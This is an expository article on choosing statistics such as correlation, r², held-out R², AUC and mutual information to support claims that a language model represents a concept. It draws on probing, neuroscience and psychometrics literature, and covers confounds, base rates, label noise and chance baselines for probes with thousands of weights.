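# Choosing effect-size measures for claims that a model represents a concept

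## What it means to say that a model represents a concept

Researchers say that a neural network represents a concept when some statistic links the concept to the numbers the network computes internally. For example, they may say that a language model represents the sentiment of a film review, the grammatical number of a subject or the gender of a doctor in a story. Depending on the study, the statistic may be a correlation, a share of variance, the accuracy with which a second, simpler model recovers the concept from the internal numbers, or the change in the network's output after an experimenter alters those numbers. These statistics measure different relations, and the same network can score near the maximum on one and near zero on another. The right choice of statistic depends on what "represents" means in the claim.

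Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate state of a network a "representation", which makes it trivially true that networks have representations. Explaining a model's behaviour requires a stronger sense of the word. For example, someone who explains an error by saying that the model took a noun for a verb needs to say how to test whether anything inside the model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

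### Activations, labels and probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of a film review, meaning whether the review is favourable. The model receives the review as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. For the last token of "The acting was wonderful", one layer might produce 4,096 numbers.

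A unit is any single number that a researcher reads from the activation. It may be one of the 4,096 entries, usually called a neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. It may also be the projection of the activation onto a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same 4,096-dimensional space. For instance, the direction could be the average activation over favourable reviews minus the average over unfavourable ones. The projection should then be higher for favourable reviews if the direction is related to sentiment.

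The concept label is the value the researcher assigns to each input, such as 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, or a star rating if the concept comes in degrees. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that the researcher trains to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe for sentiment multiplies each of the activation's 4,096 entries by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "favourable" if the total passes a threshold.

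The researcher fits the probe's weights on one set of reviews, the training data, and scores the probe on different reviews, the held-out data. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes this procedure. The split matters because a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can normally reproduce the labels of 4,000 training reviews even if someone assigned those labels by tossing a coin.

Even a held-out score needs a point of comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the model. If nine reviews in ten are favourable, a rule that ignores the activations and always predicts "favourable" scores 90.

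### Effect size and the p-value

An effect size measures how strong a relation is. A p-value instead gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a specified statistical model, usually one with no relation, were true. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

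*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* shows how p-values depend on sample size, using two groups with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations whatever the sample size, but the p-value is 0.65 with 3 observations per group and 0.000001 with 300. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, describe the same problem in a study of 11,865 children, where a correlation of about 0.04 is almost certain to reach significance although it accounts for 0.16% of the variance.

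Language models make the problem worse because activations are so easy to collect. A researcher can run a million tokens through a model in an afternoon. If those tokens counted as independent observations, a correlation of 0.002 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 while accounting for about four millionths of the variance. Testing every neuron in a layer of 4,096 would add about 200 false positives at that threshold. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons deal with the false positives, but they don't remove real correlations that are too small to matter. *Augmenting Circadian Biology Research With Data Science* gives the example of two mice whose true body temperatures differ by 0.05 °C. With a reading every minute, the difference eventually becomes significant, even after correction. In a trained network, probably very few neurons have exactly zero relation to sentiment, so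 a researcher learns little by testing against zero. P-values are still useful when data are scarce, such as when an expert has labelled forty texts by hand.

A small effect size can still matter. Dick and colleagues note that a single turn at bat explains about 0.3% of the variance in a baseball player's season average, but these small advantages add up over a season. An effect size also depends on the population used to calculate it. In their other example, the Salk polio vaccine trial, one calculation over everyone in the trial gave a correlation of 0.011, because few people caught polio. Restricting the calculation to people exposed to the virus raised the correlation to 0.74. An effect size calculated over all texts can likewise be small for a concept that appears in only one text out of a thousand, because the concept is rare.

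### Four claims under one word

Neuroscientists have argued over what counts as representation for far longer than machine-learning researchers have. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence in their field into four kinds and suggest that the scheme carries over naturally to artificial networks. In their notation, s is the feature of interest, r the neural response, n other features and b behaviour. For a language model, s becomes the concept label, r the activation or a unit, n any other property of the text, and b the model's output.

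Three of the four claims rest on two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. It is high when many values are equally likely and zero when the value is certain. If half of the reviews are favourable, the entropy of sentiment is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Mutual information, written I, measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

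I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

Here H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains once r is known. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetrical, so sentiment reduces uncertainty about the unit by as many bits as the unit reduces uncertainty about sentiment.

An invented unit shows how the claims differ. It takes each of eight levels equally often, so its entropy is 3 bits. In 90% of reviews, the unit is at one of its upper four levels when the verdict is favourable and one of its lower four when it is unfavourable. Within each half, the upper two levels go with long reviews and the lower two with short ones. Half of the reviews are long, and length is unrelated to sentiment. The choice between the two levels in each pair is noise.

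*Sensitivity* is the claim that the response is informative about the concept. Pohl and colleagues measure it as the share of the concept's entropy that the response removes:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Knowing the unit's level leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about sentiment, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the sensitivity is 0.53. A sensitivity of 1 would mean that one could read the sentiment from the unit without error. Pohl and colleagues do not expect real representations to reach 1. For example, someone who is bad at telling trees apart may represent a tree as a beech and often be wrong.

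*Specificity* is the claim that the concept accounts for much of the response's variation. The numerator stays the same and the denominator changes:

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

For the invented unit this gives 0.53 / 3, or 0.18, so most of the unit's variation comes from something other than sentiment. Any one concept should explain a much smaller share of the variation in a whole activation, however accurately a probe recovers it, because the activation's 4,096 numbers also vary with topic, grammar and position in the text. Low specificity is therefore weak evidence against a claim about the whole activation, but strong evidence against the claim that a single neuron is "the sentiment neuron".

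Sensitivity and specificity have different meanings in medicine, where sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. The invented unit would score 0.9 on both as a test for favourable reviews, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 under the definitions used here. Neuroscientists also differ in how they use these words. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls a response specific if it still depends on a feature after the analyst controls for another feature, which Pohl and colleagues treat as conditional dependence.

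*Invariance* is the claim that, for a given value of the concept, the response does not depend on other features:

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The bar means that the calculation holds s fixed. Among reviews of the same sentiment, the unit still has 2.47 bits of entropy. Length accounts for 1 of those bits, so the unit's invariance to length is 0.60. Holding s fixed is necessary because features of the world are correlated. If long reviews tended to be favourable, even a perfect sentiment unit would correlate with length.

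*Functionality* is the claim that later processing uses the information. It has no formula of this kind, because use is causal and mutual information, like correlation, cannot establish causation. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons tuned to one direction of motion. The stimulation biased reports of the motion on the screen towards that direction.

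### When colour passes for ripeness

Pohl and colleagues introduce their scheme with an example that shows the main danger in the first claim. A participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one while researchers record brain activity to test whether some response r represents ripeness. If the researchers use a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green apples do not, and they leave colour out of the analysis, a response that depends only on colour will differ between ripe and unripe apples. Its sensitivity to ripeness will be well above zero, and the researchers will report that it represents ripeness.

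The researchers can separate the effects of ripeness and color by including a variety that can stay green when ripe. When they compare ripe and unripe green apples, they find the same response to both, so the conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n) in the notation above, is zero. The response does differ between red and green ripe apples, so it also fails the test of invariance. Both comparisons require ripe green apples. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, H(s|n) would be zero and no analysis could separate the two hypotheses.

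Features of text are often correlated. Favourable reviews may contain more exclamation marks, for example, and a unit that responds to exclamation marks will then look like a sentiment unit until someone tests it on favourable reviews without them and unfavourable reviews with them. The researcher has to think of exclamation marks before designing that test, because no statistic calculated on the original reviews can identify them as the alternative explanation.

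### Which statistics bear on which claim

Decoding scores, which measure how well a probe predicts the concept from activations, are evidence about sensitivity. Accuracy at chance level suggests a sensitivity of 0, and perfect accuracy means 1. Pohl and colleagues also estimate sensitivity directly from log loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the true label a lower probability. Their estimate is the fraction by which the probe's held-out loss falls below the loss of a guess from the label frequencies alone. It is a lower bound, since the probe may be too simple or the data too few to capture the whole relation. A good score therefore shows that the information is present, but a poor score doesn't show that it is absent. Comparisons between concepts are even less reliable, since a model may look more sensitive to sentiment than to sarcasm only because its form of sentiment suits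 the probe better.

A deeper reason not to stop at sensitivity is that the input may already contain whatever information a probe finds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing cannot add information about an input, and under a mild assumption the network loses none. If so, a sufficiently powerful probe would find sentiment in the raw text too, and its success would reveal nothing about what the network had done. Similarly, a sophisticated decoder can recover an object's category from early areas of the visual system, long before the stage at which neurons become specific to category and invariant to viewing angle. Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, because a single later neuron could plausibly read out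 whatever a weighted sum can.

Measuring specificity requires predicting in the opposite direction, from concept labels to activations. Neuroscientists call a model that does this an encoding model, which is a narrower use of "encoding" than in the common claim that "the model encodes sentiment". The usual score is the proportion of variance explained, because entropy is hard to estimate for continuous, high-dimensional data. Pearson's correlation r and its square are the same in both directions, so they cannot distinguish sensitivity from specificity.

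Control comparisons provide evidence about invariance and conditional sensitivity. The researcher holds the label fixed and varies something else, or the reverse, as with the green apples. Invariance appears as a lack of difference, but a small sample can also produce that result, as can a linear measure that misses a curved relation. Pohl and colleagues therefore advise caution about findings of invariance.

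The strongest evidence for functionality comes from interventions, in which the researcher changes the activation, keeps the input fixed and measures the output. Belinkov's main objection to probing is that the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so a high score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. In the apple experiment, for example, activity might spill over into a neighbouring brain area that has no part in the decision. Recordings from that area would predict the ripeness of the apple and the participant's choice, but silencing it would not affect the choice.

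Philosophers who have applied the notion of representation to language models mostly emphasize the requirement that the information be used. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) notes that almost everything carries some information about almost everything else. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody navigates by that information, so on Yetman's account the map does not represent it. Harding also requires use, and adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In her example, BERT, an earlier language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain this by saying that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. In the scheme of Pohl and colleagues, such a mistake appears only as a sensitivity somewhat below 1. To explain it, one has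 to show that the activation for "waltzes" affected later layers the way activations for verbs normally do.

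## Correlation, squared correlation and variance explained

Researchers who test for sensitivity or specificity often report a correlation, its square or a share of variance explained. These measures are easy to convert into one another, but a correlation of 0.40 sounds respectable, while the same result sounds poor when reported as 16% of the variance. Psychologists have argued for decades about which impression is fairer. Their examples were mostly test scores and behaviour, and some of their arguments do not hold when the variables are a probe score and a concept label.

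### Definitions

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 held-out film reviews and the concept label is the star rating that came with each review. Let x be the probe's score for a review and y the rating. Pearson's correlation is

r = mean of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / (SDx × SDy)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Doubling every score or adding ten to it leaves r unchanged. Squaring r gives r², which runs from 0 to 1 and loses the sign.

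R² describes how well a model's predictions match the actual values. In-sample R² measures this on the data used to fit the model. Shalizi (2012), in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, gives its two usual definitions: the squared correlation between predictions and actual values, and the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the actual values. These agree for a linear model fitted by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error. In-sample R² is nearly useless for a probe with thousands of weights, because such a probe can reach a value close to 1 on meaningless labels.

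Held-out R² uses unseen data and counts the errors directly:

held-out R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of y)

A value of 0 means that the probe predicts no better than someone who guesses the average held-out rating every time, and a negative value means that it predicts worse. Multiplying out the squared error shows how this number relates to the correlation between predictions and ratings on the same data:

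held-out R² = r² − (k − r)² − m²

Here k is the SD of the predictions divided by the SD of the ratings, and m is the gap between the two means, in SDs of the ratings. The last two terms can only lower R², so held-out R² never exceeds r². It equals r² when the predictions have the same mean as the ratings and their SD is r times the SD of the ratings.

A probe can therefore put reviews in almost the right order and still have a low held-out R². If a probe's predictions correlate 0.90 with the ratings and have the right mean but twice the right spread (k = 2), its r² is 0.81 but its held-out R² is 0.81 − 1.21, or −0.40. This could happen if a researcher trained the probe on one website's reviews and tested it on another's, where activations vary more. Shrinking the predictions towards their mean would raise R² to 0.81. The low R² is thus evidence against the claim that this particular probe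 works on the second website, but hardly any evidence against the claim that the activations there carry information about sentiment. For a single neuron, whose activation has no natural scale in stars, r is more convenient because it doesn't depend on scale.

### What a correlation of 0.40 means

If the probe's score and the rating correlate at 0.40, the best straight-line prediction for a review one SD above average in score is a rating 0.40 SD above average. The predictions have 16% of the variance of the ratings, and the mean squared error is 16% lower than it would be for someone who always guessed the average. The typical error in stars, meaning the square root of the mean squared error, falls by less:

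fall in typical error = 1 − √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.40, knowing the probe's score reduces the typical error in predicting ratings by about 8%. If ratings have an SD of 1.25 stars, the typical error falls from 1.25 stars to 1.15.

| r | Shift in label per SD of score | r² | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 SD | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 SD | 0.04 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 SD | 0.16 | 8% |
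| 0.50 | 0.50 SD | 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 SD | 0.50 | 29% |
| 0.87 | 0.87 SD | 0.75 | 50% |

Each of the last three rows describes a relation that someone could call half of a perfect one. All the columns are correct, and the dispute is over which one should be called the "size of the effect".

### The case for leaving r unsquared

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring a correlation to evaluate effect size "actively misleading." They object that it changes the effect from its original units to squared units, and that textbooks assert its value without explaining it. They also suspect that critics use it to belittle a rival's result, since a correlation of 0.30 sounds weak when described as explaining "only" 9% of the variance.

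Squaring correlations can distort comparisons between effects, as a coin game from Darlington illustrates. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads, so the payoff is 0, 5, 10 or 15 cents. The nickel's result correlates 0.447 with the payoff and the dime's correlates 0.894. Squaring these gives 20% and 80% of the variance, which makes the dime look four times as important, although it is worth only twice as much, in line with the unsquared correlations. In *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, Del Giudice (2021) therefore recommends comparing two effects by the square root of the ratio of their shares of variance. He also acknowledges an exception. When breeders select animals for a trait, the change in the next generation is proportional to heritability, which is a share of variance, so doubling that share doubles the change.

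A network unit that adds up contributions from several concepts closely parallels the coin game. If one concept adds 5 to the unit's value and another adds 10, and each appears independently in half of all texts, the correlations are again 0.447 and 0.894, and their ratio recovers the weights. The ratio matches the weights only because the base rates are equal. If the second concept appears in only 1% of texts, its correlation with the unit drops to 0.37 and the first concept's rises to 0.93, although the weights haven't changed. The parallel is weaker for a probe score and a concept label, because the text produces both. A shift of 0.40 SD therefore describes an association between scores and ratings across reviews. Raising the score by intervening on the activation would not change the rating that came with the review.

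Hunter and Schmidt defended r in their work on hiring tests. When an employer picks the applicants with the highest scores, the average gain in job performance is proportional to r, so a test with a correlation of 0.40 gives 40% of the gain from a perfect test. The same argument applies to a researcher who uses a probe as a filter. If scores follow a normal curve, the top tenth average 1.75 SD above the mean. At r = 0.40, the reviews in that tenth should have ratings averaging 0.70 SD above the mean, if the straight-line relation holds in the tail. However, a probe can be a useful filter even if the network never uses the information.

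Ozer (1985) had a more surprising argument, that r itself can be a proportion of variance. In his common-cause model, a hidden variable c influences both x and y, which otherwise have nothing in common. With every variable scaled to an SD of 1,

x = a·c + noise, y = b·c + noise, r = a × b

The hidden variable accounts for a² of the variance in x and b² of the variance in y. If a and b are equal, both shares equal r, not r². Del Giudice gives the example of two parallel forms of a questionnaire and points out that in such cases the effect of interest is that of the hidden variable.

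Two annotators who rate the same reviews fit this model well. If their ratings correlate at 0.64 and they are equally careful, the sentiment of the text accounts for 64% of the variance in each one's ratings. A probe and an annotator fit the model badly, because a and b need not be equal. If b² = 0.64 for the annotator, then b = 0.8, so a correlation of 0.40 with the probe implies a = 0.5, and sentiment accounts for 25% of the variance in the probe's score. If the labels contained no error, the share would be 16%, which is r² again. The model also assumes that sentiment is the only common cause. If exclamation marks raise both the probe's score and the rating, they account for part of the correlation.

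D'Andrade and Dart (1990) objected to percent of variance as a measure of effect size, and their objection depends on how variability is measured. Variance averages squared distances from the mean. Abdi (2022) notes that with absolute distances instead, r represents the proportion accounted for fairly well. This is true of the predictions, whose spread at r = 0.40 is 40% of the spread of the ratings. But the errors have 92% of the original spread, and the two percentages can't be shares of a whole because they add up to 132%. With squared distances, the shares are 16% for the predictions and 84% for the errors, which add up to 100%. The same arithmetic applies to probes and questionnaires.

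The unsquared correlation is most useful when both variables are binary and evenly split. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r2 as an effect size statistic*, bases his argument on this case, and Funder and Ozer recommend Rosenthal and Rubin's table for it. For example, if a probe is tested on 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews and calls 100 of the 200 favourable, a correlation of 0.40 means that it classifies 70 of each kind correctly. It makes 60 errors, compared with about 100 from random guessing, so the percentage reduction in errors, 40%, equals r.

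The correspondence no longer holds for a rare concept. If 100 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and a probe flags 100 texts and again has a correlation of 0.40 with the label, about 41 of its flags are correct. The probe then makes about 118 errors (59 false alarms and 59 misses), more than a rule that never flags anything, which makes 100.

### The case for squaring, and for prediction error

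The standard argument for r² is that it can be interpreted in terms of prediction. According to the course page *Interpreting r*, intermediate values of r² give a proportional reduction in error, while r has no such interpretation until it is squared. The error here is squared error, which Downey argues in *Correlation, determination, and prediction error* is rarely what people who want a prediction care about. He thinks both r and r² therefore make a relation sound stronger than it is. In his simulated data, two sets of test scores correlate at 0.82 and R² is 0.66, but the typical error falls by only 42%.

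A weaker correlation improves prediction less. In *What size is that correlation?*, Downey considers a correlation of 0.36 between two standardised scores. Predicting the second score from the first gives an average error of 0.75 SD, compared with 0.80 SD without knowing the first. A person above average on the first score has a 62% chance of being above average on the second.

Funder and Ozer would call the same correlation large. They propose that in psychology an r of 0.10 is small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large, and that 0.40 or more is likely to be a gross overestimate. They base these benchmarks on what psychologists usually find. Downey replies that an effect can be large for its field and still be small, which seems right for probes. The correlations typical of personality research have no bearing on activations, where a probe can fit 4,096 weights to whatever the researcher is looking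 for. A better benchmark would be the score of the same kind of probe on the raw text or on an untrained network.

Downey's arithmetic applies to probes without further assumptions, as long as the predictions are on the right scale. Whether a reduction in error matters depends on the claim. An 8% reduction is nearly useless for reading the sentiment of one particular review from its activation, but a modest reduction can be enough to support the claim that the activation is informative about sentiment.

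Claims about information give another reason to prefer r² to r. If score and label jointly follow a normal distribution, their mutual information in bits is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which is 0.13 bits at r = 0.40 and 0.03 bits at r = 0.20. Halving the correlation removes about three quarters of the information, as it does of r². It is therefore better to use r² or bits when comparing how informative two units are about a concept. For comparing the weights of two concepts in one unit, r is better, with the caution about base rates.

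### Batting averages and the word "explained"

Other critics doubt that any such number measures importance. The baseball figure of 0.3% goes back to Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, who wanted to know how much of the variance in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill. He scored a hit as 1 and anything else as 0, and took skill to be a player's true batting average. Averages in the major leagues cluster around 0.270 with an SD of about 0.025. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with mean μ is μ(1 − μ), so the share due to skill is

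0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) = 0.0032

or about a third of 1%. Abelson asked graduate students and faculty in Yale's psychology department to estimate the figure. The median of 61 answers was 25%, and only one person guessed too low. Comparing a very good batter (0.320) with a very poor one (0.220) raises the share to just 1.3%.

Leaving the correlation unsquared doesn't resolve the paradox. The good batter gets 100 more hits than the poor one in every 1,000 turns, yet the correlation between skill and outcome is only 0.113. Abelson pointed out that the effect of skill builds up over a season, and added that a team needs several hits close together to score. He concluded that a tiny share of variance can't be defended this way if the effect doesn't build up.

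Hanley, in an unpublished reply from 1986, drew a different lesson. A single turn at bat is a very poor measurement of a batter, so the remedy is to average many turns before calculating anything. With m turns per player, the share due to skill becomes

skill variance / (skill variance + chance variance / m)

which reaches 55% for 400 turns, a correlation of 0.74 between a player's observed and true averages.

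For language models, the turn at bat corresponds to a token and the season to a text. Suppose a unit's value at one token correlates 0.10 with the sentiment of the whole review, so that sentiment accounts for 1% of its variance. If everything else were independent noise, averaging the unit over 100 tokens would raise the correlation to 0.71. But tokens from one review share a topic and an author, so they are not independent. If such shared features account for another 10% of the unit's variance, averaging cannot remove their effect, and the correlation cannot rise above about 0.30 however long the review is. The effect also doesn't accumulate for a concept that a text mentions only once. It seems right to apply Downey's condition here, that anyone who defends a small correlation on the grounds that its effects accumulate should provide a model of how they add up. For a network, that model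 should also show that a later layer pools the unit's values across tokens.

Shalizi objects to the word "explained". He fitted a smooth curve to the number of deaths per day in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, using only the date. R² was 0.35 as a squared correlation and 0.33 as a ratio of variances, which differ because the curve is not a least-squares line. It would be wrong to say that the date explains a third of the variation in deaths. A second model, using temperature and air pollution, had an R² of 0.27, and adding the date raised it to 0.30. Temperature is a plausible cause of deaths and the date is not, but R² can't distinguish between them. Shalizi suggests describing the variance as "retained" by the predictions instead. The same caution applies to activations, since position in the text could predict an activation without explaining it, and a response to exclamation marks could be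 mistaken for a response to sentiment.

A high R² does not show that a relation is linear. In the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, Ford fitted a straight line to data generated from a steep curve and obtained an R² of 0.85. So an R² of 0.85 between a direction and a star rating does not by itself support the claim that the network represents the rating on a linear scale. A scatter plot would show whether the relation is straight or curved.

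### The range of texts and the noise in labels

Even when the relation between score and label is fixed, r and R² depend on the choice of texts. If the label is a straight-line function of the score plus noise of constant variance s, and v is the variance of the score, then

R² = b²v / (b²v + s)

where b is the slope. Shalizi points out that R² can take any value between 0 and 1 as v changes, while the accuracy of the predictions remains the same. Ford's simulation makes this concrete. With x running from 1 to 10, R² was 0.94. With x running from 1 to 2, and the same slope and the same noise, it was 0.15. The mean squared error was 0.65 both times.

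A probe's r and R² also depend on how much the labels vary in the test set. Suppose a probe predicts star ratings with a typical error of 0.9 stars, and its predictions across a broad sample of reviews have an SD of 1.2 stars. Then R² is 0.64 and r is 0.80. With the same typical error on a set of lukewarm reviews, where the predictions have an SD of 0.3 stars, R² is 0.10 and r is 0.32. On a set of very positive and very negative reviews, where the SD is 2 stars, R² is 0.83 and r is 0.91. A researcher who builds a dataset from clear-cut examples, which is a sensible way to train a probe, will therefore report a higher correlation than one who samples ordinary text, even if their probes are equally good. Reporting the typical error and the SD of the label alongside r lets readers separate the probe's accuracy from the spread of the labels.

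Errors in the labels lower the correlation too. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure, and the classical formula for attenuation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error in the ratings. In the Ozer example, two annotators correlate at 0.64, so even a perfect sentiment unit could not be expected to correlate above √0.64 = 0.80 with one annotator's ratings. The correction raises an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.50, and the variance explained from 16% to 25%. The documentation of metafor, a software package for meta-analysis, applies this correction to studies of job interviews. It also divides the sampling variance by the product of the reliabilities,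 because the corrected correlation is less certain than the observed one.

For probes, it makes sense to correct for errors in the label, because a claim about sentiment concerns the text rather than one annotator's opinion of it. Removing the annotator's errors therefore brings the correlation closer to the claim. Correcting for noise in the score usually doesn't make sense, since a claim about a particular unit concerns its actual values, including the noise. The formula also assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to errors in the score. This assumption fails if the annotators and the model both read ironic praise as sincere. Their shared mistakes raise the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. A probe trained on the same annotators' ratings is especially prone to this problem, because it can learn their habits along with the concept.

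Label errors lower the correlation most when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and an annotator labels texts with and without it at 99% accuracy. She correctly marks 99 of the 100 but also marks 99 of the other 9,900, so half of her positive labels are wrong. A unit that detected the concept perfectly would correlate only 0.70 with her labels. If half of the texts contained the concept, the correlation would be 0.98 at the same accuracy.

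### Rare concepts

Base rates affect r even with perfect labels. For a binary concept, the standardised difference d measures how far apart a unit's scores are for texts with and without the concept:

d = (mean score with the concept − mean score without it) / SD within each group

McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give the conversions between d and r, where p is the base rate:

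r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

d = r / √((1 − r²) × p(1 − p))

The correlation r depends on the base rate p, which does not appear in the definition of d. The variance of the binary label, p(1 − p), shrinks as the concept becomes rarer, so a low base rate is another case of restricted range.

AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, doesn't depend on the base rate either. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same SD, the difference between two such texts has a mean of d and an SD of √2, in units of the within-group SD. This gives

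AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

A unit with d = 0.873 shows how much the measures can differ. The last column of the table uses a threshold halfway between the two group means. For this unit, that threshold flags 67% of texts with the concept and 33% of texts without it.

| Base rate | d | AUC | r | r² | Flagged texts that contain the concept |
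|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.873 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.873 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.064 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.873 | 0.73 | 0.087 | 0.0075 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.873 | 0.73 | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 0.2% |

The unit is the same in every row. An r² of 0.0075 and an AUC of 0.73 can describe the same unit on the same data. Units with equal correlations can also differ greatly in how well they separate their concepts. At a base rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.40 requires d = 4.4 and an AUC of 0.999, which is almost perfect separation. Ranking concepts by r therefore tends to put common concepts ahead of rare ones that the network separates better.

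McGrath and Meyer describe research in which a questionnaire on hopelessness predicted suicide among psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.077 and a d of 0.727. Of these patients, 1.3% took their own lives. If the two groups had been the same size, the same d would have given a correlation of about 0.34. In Rosenthal's example, which *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* repeats, aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack while accounting for 0.11% of the variance. The unsquared correlation is also small, at about 0.03, so squaring it makes little difference here.

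McGrath and Meyer don't consider r's sensitivity to the base rate a defect, because a rare condition is harder to predict and r reflects that difficulty. They advise deciding whether the base rate is part of the claim. It matters for the claim that a probe can pick out texts about chemical weapons from ordinary traffic. At a base rate of 1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.73 would raise about 49 false alarms for every correct flag at the halfway threshold. If the claim is only that a unit's values differ between texts with and without the concept, d or AUC is the better choice because the base rate isn't part of that claim.

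Researchers often build probing datasets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A correlation from such a dataset applies to a population in which half of the texts contain the concept. The formulas can convert it to a realistic base rate, turning 0.40 into 0.087 at 1%, but only if the separation between the two groups stays the same. That is doubtful if the negative examples were all film reviews and the probe will be used on recipes, legal contracts and computer code. Such a change can also affect d and AUC, because both depend on which texts make up each group.

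McGrath and Meyer note that the conversions are inexact when the two groups have unequal variances. The formula for AUC also assumes that each group's scores are normally distributed. A sparse-autoencoder feature that is zero on most tokens and large on a few violates both assumptions, so a researcher should calculate its AUC directly from the ranking of the texts, counting each tie as half.

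## What chance looks like in thousands of dimensions

Chance rarely produces a large correlation between two variables. If someone labels 300 reviews by tossing a coin, the correlation between those labels and any one neuron's activation has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and r² averages 0.003. Rules of thumb such as "an r of 0.30 is large" are meant for comparisons between two variables. But a linear probe combines 4,096 numbers, and a researcher looking for a sentiment neuron picks the best of 4,096 candidates, so even coin-toss labels can produce effect sizes that look large by these rules. Each statistic therefore needs its own null baseline, the value it takes when the claimed relation is absent by construction.

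### Fitting thousands of weights

Suppose the labels of n inputs are unrelated to the activations. After the researcher subtracts their mean, the labels form a vector that can vary in n − 1 dimensions, and on average each dimension holds an equal share of its squared length. One irrelevant neuron picks out one dimension, so its expected r² is 1/(n − 1). *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the full distribution of this r² for normally distributed variables. A least-squares probe on p neurons covers p dimensions, and the shares add up:

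expected in-sample R² = p / (n − 1)

With 4,096 neurons and 5,000 inputs, a linear probe fitted to random labels has an expected R² of 0.82, so its fitted values correlate with those labels at about 0.91. Across sets of random labels, the standard deviation of R² is below 0.01 under the distribution that the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives for normal noise. With 4,097 inputs or fewer, R² is 1.

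Correlations between neurons don't lower this baseline unless some neurons are exact linear combinations of others. Least squares can assign arbitrarily large weights, so it can use directions in which the activations barely vary as fully as those in which they vary widely. If all 4,096 entries were linear combinations of the same 500 numbers, p would be 500 and the expected R² would fall to 0.10.

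The direction of prediction matters much more. In an encoding model that predicts all 4,096 entries from one binary label, p is 1 and the expected R² is 0.0002 on the same 5,000 inputs. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) shows that R² is also inflated when, as here, group labels account for the variance of many response variables at once. But with so few predictors, the inflation is small unless there are also few inputs.

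For binary labels, the corresponding question is how often a linear probe can classify random labels without a single error. Thomas Cover answered it in 1965 by counting. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. For n points and N adjustable parameters, including the threshold, this leads to

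separable labellings = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, N−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A probe with two inputs and a threshold has three parameters. It can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. The share is always one half when there are twice as many points as parameters. For 4,096 neurons and a threshold, that happens at 8,194 inputs. The change around this point is abrupt: the probe can separate over 98% of random labellings of 8,000 inputs, but only about 1% of those of 8,400.

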